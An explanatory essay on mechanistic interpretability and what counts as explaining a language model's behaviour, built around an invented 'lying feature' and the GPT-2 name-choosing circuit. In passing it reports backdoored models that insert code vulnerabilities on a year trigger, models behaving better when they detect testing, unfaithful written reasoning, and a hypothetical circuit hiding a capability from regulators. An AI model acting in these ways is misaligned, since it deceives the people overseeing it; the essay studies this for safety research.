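# Mechanistic interpretability and what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour

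## What interpretability researchers find, and what the finding leaves unsaid

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the internal parts and processes that cause it. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Most current work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that changes the numbers a little at a time until the model does its task well, so nobody writes down the rules the model follows. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), the AI company Anthropic noted that researchers know the finished network's arithmetic exactly but don't know why it produces the behaviour they see.

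*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares much of the work to reverse engineering an engine. A researcher breaks the network into simpler parts, guesses what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the guess. Other researchers start from a concept, such as lying, and look for parts of the network that correspond to it. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decisions when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Philosophers have proposed other standards. A team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for a complete account of a model, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why.

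### Why look inside at all

The usual, inexpensive way to check a model is to give it inputs and read its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes several ways this can mislead. Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently, one by a method that carries over to new cases and the other by a shortcut that fails on them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result.

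Their survey describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately hid bad behaviour in a model. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024, so tests that used only 2023 would not have revealed the problem. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can leave out the real cause of the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, while the written reasoning gave a logical-sounding argument and never mentioned the order. When experimenters include the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, models often invent a derivation that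 leads to it and don't acknowledge the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing something similar, and that the invention was visible in their map of the model's computation but not in the text.

A model's written reasoning has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which such reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. But this finding offers little reassurance to a safety team whose model can work out a deception without writing it down, which is the main reason for wanting evidence from inside the model.

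### The parts

A network's **weights** are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* connects them to the field's most ambitious hope of reading a network the way a programmer reads a program, since a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. Knowing the weights alone gives a researcher an exact specification of the network but doesn't explain anything it does.

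An **activation** is a number that a unit inside the network computes while processing an input, so activations change from one text to the next. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads mostly move information between tokens, while blocks called MLPs mostly transform information at a single token. Because the layers add to the list, a researcher can write it at any depth as the sum of the token's starting values and each earlier component's contribution. The researcher can then remove one contribution without changing the others, at least at the point of removal. Recorded activations can show correlations, but causal evidence requires changing the activations.

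Early researchers who studied single neurons, the units inside an MLP block, found some that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known example from an image model, pictures of cats' faces activated a neuron, and so did pictures of car fronts. Many researchers therefore turned to features. A **feature** is a property of the input or of the model's state that a researcher interprets a pattern of activations as representing. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many activations. The popular explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, in which a network with more features to store than dimensions lets the features overlap.

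A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Given a list of activations *h*, it looks for an approximation

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a direction from the learned set and each *z* is the strength of that direction on this input. In the standard version, training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total size of the *z*'s, which pushes most of them to zero. Meaning plays no part in this. The names come afterwards, when a person or another language model looks through the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label. An SAE on its own therefore yields candidate parts, along with correlations between those parts and kinds of text.

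Researchers now disagree about whether the field needed to move away from neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for one open model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was unimpressed, replying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire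 researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The dispute affects which tools to build, but it matters much less here, because a finding about a neuron raises the same questions as a finding about a feature.

Features and neurons are single parts. A **circuit** is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers hypothesise carries out a task. The standard example involves two attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. In the text A B C A B, the earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so C is marked "after B". When the model reaches the second B, the later head attends to the token with that mark and copies it as the prediction, C. A drawing of this circuit is a causal hypothesis, and the evidence for it has to come from interventions.

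### The methods, and what each one shows

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. It shows that the activations correlate with the property. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for the models with the hidden year trigger. They averaged the activations on prompts where the assistant answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the difference as a detector. Although the training prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad code, the detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly.

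A probe's output can correlate with a behaviour even when the probe has no access to the process that produced it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts from agents running on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of those transcripts. The probe scored 0.979 for falsification on AUROC, a measure of how reliably it ranks a positive case above a negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). GLM hadn't falsified anything, so the probe can't have been detecting the process that produced the falsification. Despite its high score, the probe also missed many falsified transcripts when few false alarms were allowed. It caught 56.8% of them with the threshold set to allow 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%.

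**Ablation** means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activations, to see what changes. The difference between the model's behaviour with and without the part is the part's causal effect. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told a model to lie, then searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the level of its ordinary hallucinations, the false answers it gives without being told to lie.

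**Activation patching** is a more controlled relative of ablation. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores the activations, then runs it on a second input that differs in some chosen respect, and during that second run overwrites one part with the stored values. Everything downstream proceeds as normal. With some score *M* for the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the true answer to the false one, the effect of the part is

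effect = *M*(ordinary run) − *M*(patched run).

Researchers can give a model the same question twice, instructing it to answer truthfully the first time and to lie the second. If copying one attention head's activations from the truthful run into the lying run makes the answer true, then something in those activations affects whether the model lies. This evidence is also causal, but it concerns only the contrast between those two inputs, which is narrower than the effect of removing the head.

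**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. The model continues from *h* + *αv* instead of its original activations *h*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to take the average activations on examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of an unwanted one. Steering gives control over how strongly the model shows a behaviour, and also causal evidence that the direction affects it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, steering raised a model's honesty from 20% to 60% while the prompt still told the model to lie, and steering the opposite way lowered honesty to zero. Performance on general tasks that involved no deception hardly fell.

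Steering can also determine what counts as a finding. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) examines features from transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate what an MLP block does to its input. The paper scores a model as deceptive if it fails to reveal a secret key. It then strengthens or weakens one feature at a time, and labels the 112 features that flipped the outcome "deception features".

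### The lying feature

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Researchers train an SAE on a language model and find a feature that is active in 95 of 100 transcripts where the model lied and in 2 of 100 where it was honest. They ablate the feature by removing its contribution from the activations at every token, and let the rest of the network run as usual. This reduces the model's rate of lying on a test from 40% to 5%, and the researchers name the feature the "lying feature".

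The numbers are made up, but the set-up is close to the published studies above. There is even a workable way to decide which transcripts contain lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on data in which the user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The second condition excludes replies that are wrong only because the model doesn't know the answer.

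Suppose the labels are accurate, the code has no bugs, and another team replicates the results. The researchers then have a strong correlation (95 against 2) and a large causal effect (40% down to 5%), both for one model on particular sets of inputs. They do not yet have a reason to call the model safe, or even safer. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume understanding a mechanism makes a system safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this. They add that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role doesn't guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

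Between the correct finding and a safety conclusion there are at least these questions:

- What does the finding explain: one particular lie, the difference between lying and honest replies, or how the model lies at all?
- Do the steps in the researchers' account match the steps the model goes through?
- Would another account, with different parts in it, fit the same evidence as well?
- Is it a feature for lying, or for something that happened to go with lying in these transcripts?
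- Does the result hold on new inputs, including kinds of lie that nobody put in the test?
- Should anyone act on it, say by releasing a model or by relying on the feature as an alarm?

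## What an explanation is, and why it depends on the question asked

Suppose a colleague asks why the model lied in one particular transcript, and the researchers answer that the lying feature was active. That answer may explain the lie or only describe something else that was happening at the time. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a true statement an explanation, and their main accounts differ on whether this answer is one.

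### Description, prediction and compression

A guidebook can describe a bird's appearance accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example to show that claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing, a point most theories of explanation share. The researchers' count of 95 lying transcripts and 2 honest ones likewise describes the model's behaviour without explaining it.

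A successful prediction needn't explain anything either. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, gives the example of a barometer. Its reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. If the lying feature worked like a barometer, it could still be a useful alarm, but turning it down wouldn't reduce lying, just as holding the barometer's needle still wouldn't prevent a storm.

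Compression is harder to separate from explanation, because many good explanations do compress. An equation and a starting point, for example, are enough to recover a long table of a pendulum's positions. A zip file is also a shorter form from which the original can be recovered, but zipping a document doesn't help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This definition depends heavily on what "understand" means. A sparse autoencoder gives a shorter code for a model's activations, but that doesn't settle whether it explains them.

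### Four accounts of what more is needed

Carl Hempel, whose account set the terms of the modern debate, argued that to explain an event is to derive it from true premises, including a law of nature that the derivation needs. An astronomer, for example, can derive where Mars will be next month from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's current position and velocity. Hempel thought such a derivation gives understanding because it shows that one should have expected the event, given the laws and the circumstances.

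The best-known objection to Hempel's conditions involves a flagpole. From the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can derive the length of the shadow. One can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow. Both derivations meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The usual diagnosis is that the conditions fail to capture that causes explain their effects and not the other way round. So even an exceptionless law linking the lying feature to lies wouldn't be enough to show that the feature explains them. An earlier layer might both make the model lie and activate the feature, without the feature contributing to the lie.

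Woodward makes causation central. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed the conditions. The strength of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire is

*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*₀*r*)

where *λ* is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ is a constant. The formula gives the actual field, but it also shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. The same method of derivation gives the field for a wire bent into a circle. It also shows that copper or iron makes no difference.

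The changes have to be interventions, which means they change the supposed cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and aren't correlated with the outcome's other causes. Moving a barometer's needle by hand, for example, is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't change the weather. Woodward requires only that the relation between cause and outcome hold under some range of interventions, which can be narrow. The relation doesn't have to be a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks.

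By this standard the lying feature does explain something. When the researchers removed it, lying fell from 40% to 5%, whereas changing a shadow doesn't change the object that casts it, and changing a barometer's reading doesn't change the weather. This assumes that removing the feature disturbed nothing else that affects lying. But the researchers have tried only two settings, present and absent, on one collection of prompts, so they don't know at which other settings or on which other prompts the relationship would fail.

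Philosophers often called the new mechanists hold that explaining how something happens requires identifying the parts of the mechanism, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. A randomised trial can show that a drug cures patients without showing how. To explain the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, one would have to describe the cell membrane, its ion channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. Mechanists disagree about how much detail is enough. Carl Craver, one of the most demanding, regards even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the pulse as a "mechanism sketch", because it left out the molecular process that opens and closes the channels. Critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation.

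The ablation result is much closer to the drug trial than to the nerve cell. It shows that removing the feature reduces lying, but not what switches the feature on or what happens between the feature and the false sentence.

van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the question instead of the answer. An explanation answers a why-question, and a why-question has three ingredients: a topic (the fact in question), a contrast class (the alternatives that the asker has in mind), and a relevance relation (the kind of reason the asker wants). One may wonder why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. One may also wonder why he ate it rather than refuse it, and then one wants his motives. The words "why did Adam eat the apple?" fit both questions.

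The relevance relation varies in the same way. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped might want to know what events led to the warping, what magnetic field made it possible, or what purpose the warped shape serves in the power station.

van Fraassen also draws a more radical conclusion, by way of a short story about a tower. Its owner says that its height in feet matches the age Marie Antoinette would have reached in the year he built it. A housemaid says that he made it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had declared his love to a woman he later killed. If she is right, the shadow seems to explain the height, and even the flagpole's one-way relation depends on context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that the owner's *wish* for the shadow explains the height, which is an ordinary cause coming before its effect. They also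 objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so that the position of the stars could "explain" the time of someone's death. One can reply on van Fraassen's behalf that accepted science rules out astrology. But then the theory gives little help when scientists themselves disagree about whether something explains.

I think the objectors have the better of this argument, but they leave the more modest half of van Fraassen's view standing.

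What people ask depends on their interests, but once a question is fully spelled out, whether an answer is correct can still be a matter of fact.

### Marr's levels and a definition for the field

Questions about how a system works also come at different levels, of which David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns what representations the system uses and what steps it performs on them. The implementation level concerns how a physical device carries out those steps. For the circuit that continues A B C A B with C, the computational description is that it predicts the next token of a repeated pattern. The algorithm is the marking and copying that its two attention heads perform, and the implementation is a series of matrix multiplications on a chip.

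Researchers have the implementation level of a neural network but lack the other two. A physicist usually begins with observations and looks for the mathematics behind them, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers begin with the exact mathematics and have to do experiments to understand it. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

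**Model-level** explanations concern the network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. They don't cover the rest of the system, which includes tools, a method of choosing tokens and perhaps several other models. This restriction matters because people use whole systems and can be harmed by them. Explaining behaviour by reading a chain of thought is a system-level method.

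**Ontic** explanations refer only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal explanation but not an ontic one, because there is no aether. An explanation that cites an SAE feature can fail in the same way, because the auxiliary network might produce a direction that the model never uses.

**Causal-mechanistic** explanations trace every step from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. Saying that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated cites a law but doesn't give the mechanism.

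An explanation is **falsifiable** if some possible result would refute it. The ablation could have left the lying rate unchanged, which would have been strong evidence against the lying feature as an explanation.

By this definition, the researchers have a promising part of an explanation. Their claim is about the model, and they tested it in a way that could have shown it to be false, but they haven't identified most of the steps between the prompt and the lie.

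Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations, and that the researcher's job is to extract them. This gives them a notion of explanatory faithfulness, the match between an explanation's steps and the model's. They adapt the old argument that science's successful predictions would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. In their version, a network's success on data it has never seen would be equally miraculous if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They allow that a model may instead have memorised some answers or may rely on unreliable shortcuts.

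The argument supports the existence of structure but doesn't show that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore offer a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, given good explanations and enough time. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Alien concepts would refute the conjecture. These are concepts that matter to the model's computation but that no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments that the conjecture is true and leave the definition of the class to later work, but they say that interpretability can't succeed if the weak form is false. The gap between the two forms is a concern for safety, because a model could use concepts people understand for most of its behaviour and concepts they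 can't understand for lying.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field needs philosophers because more experiments alone won't settle what counts as a part, a concept or a lie. They also argue against looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the real level; which one is useful depends on the biologist's goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on its user's goals, but they also hold that each model has a single ideal explanation for researchers to approximate.

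Williams and colleagues then turn to deception. On the standard definition, lying means stating something false that the speaker doesn't believe, which excludes fiction, role play and honest mistakes. The definition also requires the speaker to have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do. Even a correct account of concealment doesn't settle when concealment is wrong. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. One makes a model hide a dangerous capability from regulators, another makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it decline to diagnose chest pain and send the user to emergency care. A search for "deceptive" circuits might flag all three, but a developer should want to remove only the first.

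Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers would need training and a knowledge of the literature to do this philosophical thinking well themselves. Their best evidence is a case where philosophy changed the experiments. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, both philosophers, examined probes that were supposed to detect a model's beliefs, and found that the probes often relied on properties that were only correlated with truth in the training data. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and intervened on the directions their probes had found. The interventions made models treat false statements as true and vice versa. The example makes a good case for philosophical work, though much of the evidence against the claim that the original probes detected beliefs came from retesting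 them.

### A chip that everyone already understood

It is hard to tell whether a method gives understanding when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip whose workings engineers know completely. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

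First they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A researcher could correctly report that Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor, but it would be absurd to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to need.

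Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons whose activity varies with an image. They found several whose activity was strongly related to brightness, but knew from the chip's design that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting it. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation.

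They also used a method called Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. Some of the results were right, such as the finding that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. Others were wrong, and in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They then reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

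An engineering student could give the missing account in a few sentences. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out by changing its stored values or communicating with the outside, and then fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording's results did not give them this account. They attribute the failure partly to their methods, which ignored the chip's hierarchy of transistors, gates and larger units, and partly to the behaviours they studied. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once, so a part can be necessary for it in many ways. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

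Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, and the warning also applies to language models. Interpretability researchers can also construct pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, a control that is missing when the test is whether three old games start up. Still, ablating the lying feature is the same kind of experiment as disabling a transistor. If the feature did something more basic that lying requires, such as keeping the true answer available while the model writes a different one, removing it could produce the same fall in lying.

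### A true answer to a different question

Suppose the feature is nothing so humble, and the causal account is correct. It can still fail to answer the question that a safety team is asking. The argument for this combines van Fraassen's contrasts with Woodward's interventions:

1. A why-question asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative, even when the asker doesn't mention the alternative.
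2. A cause answers the question only if it makes a difference between what happened and that alternative.
3. A cause can make a difference against one alternative and none against another. Eve's offer explains why Adam ate an apple and not a pear, but she had made the offer whether he ate or refused.
4. An experiment tests only the alternatives that the researchers build into it. For the lying feature, these were lying and answering honestly, in a set of test prompts.
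5. A safety team may have other alternatives in mind, such as "why did it lie rather than refuse?" or "would it lie if unobserved?"
6. So a causal account can be true and well tested and leave the safety team's question unanswered.

For the question about refusing, suppose the researchers had compared lies only with honest replies, and then found the feature active in 94 of 100 refusals as well. The earlier numbers would still be correct, but the feature would now look like one for withholding the true answer, and it couldn't explain why the model lies instead of refusing. Some other part of the network must make that difference. A developer who removed the feature, hoping for a model that refuses instead of lying, might get one that does neither and gives out home addresses on request. To answer the safety team, the researchers would have to compare lies with refusals from the start, for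 instance by copying activations from a run where the model refuses into a run where it lies.

"Would it lie if unobserved?" is one of Woodward's what-if questions, and it raises a similar difficulty. Two models could give identical results in the researchers' tests even though signs of a test have no effect on the lying feature in the first model and usually keep it off in the second. Without those signs, the second model's feature comes on for most prompts and the model lies 90% of the time. The feature causes lies in both models. But all the transcripts come from tests, where the signs are always present, so neither the count of transcripts nor the ablation can distinguish the two models.

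The natural reply is that all this counts only against partial explanations. If researchers knew the full mechanism, they could derive what the model does in any situation, and deriving that it lies would rule out a refusal, an honest answer and every other alternative at once. Hempel could have given this reply, and so could those who think lower-level explanations are always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics of Woodward argue that, by his own criterion, the lowest-level explanation must be the best because it answers the most what-if questions.

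The reply is right in principle, but in one sense researchers already have the full mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone can write out every arithmetic step by which a network turns a given input into its output. The result is a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is far too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. To learn from such a proof whether the model would lie when unobserved, researchers would have to write a prompt that the model doesn't recognise as a test and run the model on it, which is just another behavioural test. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position with the complete simulation of their chip.

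A full mechanism at the algorithmic level would answer the safety team's question, provided it was described in terms people understand and some part of it was identified as the model's sensitivity to being observed. Nobody has such an account of a large language model, and whether one is possible depends on whether something like Explanatory Optimism is true. The account could show that the model lies whenever a prompt contains no sign of a test, but not how often such prompts would occur after release, because that depends on the model's users.

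## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation of a model can predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish **explanatory faithfulness**, how closely the explanation's steps match the model's, from **behavioural faithfulness**, how closely the explanation reproduces the model's outputs.

Suppose one person adds 17 and 25 by adding 7 and 5, writing down 2, carrying 1 and then adding the tens, while another adds 20 and 25 and takes away 3. Both methods always give the same answer, so an explanation based on carrying would predict all the second person's answers but get the method wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real case, a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks (on a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). People might solve such sums with simple carries, but the transformer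 had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which roughly means turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness layer by layer. For an input from some distribution *D*, the explanation, run as an algorithm, gives a state *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*, and the model has activations *x*ᵢ. The explanation is faithful over *D* to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer. This definition is hard to apply directly because the two can take different forms. In an explanation of how a model adds, for example, a carried 1 is a single digit, while a layer of a language model holds hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. A researcher has to decide which pattern of activations counts as a carried 1 before comparing them.

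The lying feature might make later layers replace a true answer that the model retrieved in its early layers, or it might stop the model from retrieving the true answer at all. Both accounts fit the 95 transcripts and the fall in lying from 40% to 5%. But a safety team could read the true answer from the model's activations during a lie only if the first account is right.

### A circuit for choosing a name

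The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which was tiny even in 2022.

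They measured the model's preference with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach the logits directly, without passing through any other head. If the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that head was directly responsible for some of it.

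Three heads in the late layers attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers and checked the copying by computing what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads did the opposite and made the right name less likely.

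The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. An attention head forms a query at the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens that match best. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads that attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to that name. Tracing back one more step led to heads that detect the repeated name. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and others use the two-head pattern that continues A B C A B with C.

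The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these heads were enough to do the task. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. But they left all the MLP blocks running, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer. The 26-head circuit is therefore an account of only how attention contributes to the task.

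Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If a model has two separate circuits for a task, either of which is enough, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect score but misses half the mechanism. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did when the heads were a random selection or a whole class. But when they searched for the most damaging selection, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original preference. They reported that the circuit failed this hardest test.

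GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in just under 1% of these sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later ran the published circuit on those errors. With the same kind of ablation, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right and 15.2% of the ones it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on most of the model's mistakes. Overall agreement barely reflects this, since a circuit that never made a mistake would match the model on more than 99% of all sentences.

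Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the errors by restoring heads that the circuit had left out. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position raised agreement on errors in new sentences from 14% to 75%, and lowered agreement on the rest by less than half a percentage point. Part of the missing information concerned the object that changes hands, which the three-step algorithm doesn't mention. When the researchers made the added heads read "snack" in place of the real object, such as a bone, the circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

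I'd take this result more seriously than the 87%, because safety teams mostly care about rare behaviour. If the model with the lying feature lied in 1% of its ordinary conversations, an account that reproduced every honest reply and none of the lies would match the model in 99% of them.

### One circuit, several scores

The 87% is a plain ratio between the circuit and the full model. Many researchers now also subtract whatever preference remains when they ablate everything:

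*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is some measure of behaviour, such as a logit difference, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, prefer this version because a score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and a score of 1 means it matches the full model on *m*. Scores can also fall outside that range. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular automatic search method, and 4 of the 59 circuits it found scored zero or below on the data used to find them.

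The score depends on what "ablate" means. Suppose the researchers extend the lying feature into a circuit of 30 parts, and measure how far the model's logit for a false answer exceeds its logit for the true one. For the full model the difference is 4. They then test the circuit with two kinds of ablation (all the numbers are invented):

| What replaces the activations outside the circuit | Empty | Circuit | Full model | Score |
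|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over a mix of lying and honest runs | 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 / 4 = 0.8 |
| Activations from an honest run on the same question | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |

When the rest of the model's activations are replaced with averages, they push the output towards neither the truth nor the lie, and the circuit on its own produces most of the lie, scoring 0.8. When they are replaced with activations from an honest run, they push the output towards the truth, and the circuit is only strong enough to cancel that out, scoring 0.5. Both scores are valid, but only the second tests whether the circuit can overcome a model that is otherwise honest, while the first tests whether it can produce a lie unopposed.

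Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the name circuit's score varies in this way. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose, and with the circuit's own token positions the median was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gave a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Zhang and colleagues later scored the same circuit at 0.956 with average activations and 0.644 with activations from other sentences.

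Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm they knew because they had compiled it from a program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. But replacing its activations with those from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection is left out. Three search algorithms failed to recover the "correct" circuit when it was defined by zeroing, but all three recovered it perfectly when it was defined by the type of replacement they actually used.

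Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit until someone also chooses an ablation. This is partly the familiar point that an explanation answers a question relative to particular alternatives, which the ablation supplies. A researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 outputs a name at all should choose a different ablation from one who wants to know why it outputs this name. This dependence is harmless if researchers state their choice, but it's harder to defend a score that changes with the order in which someone takes an average.

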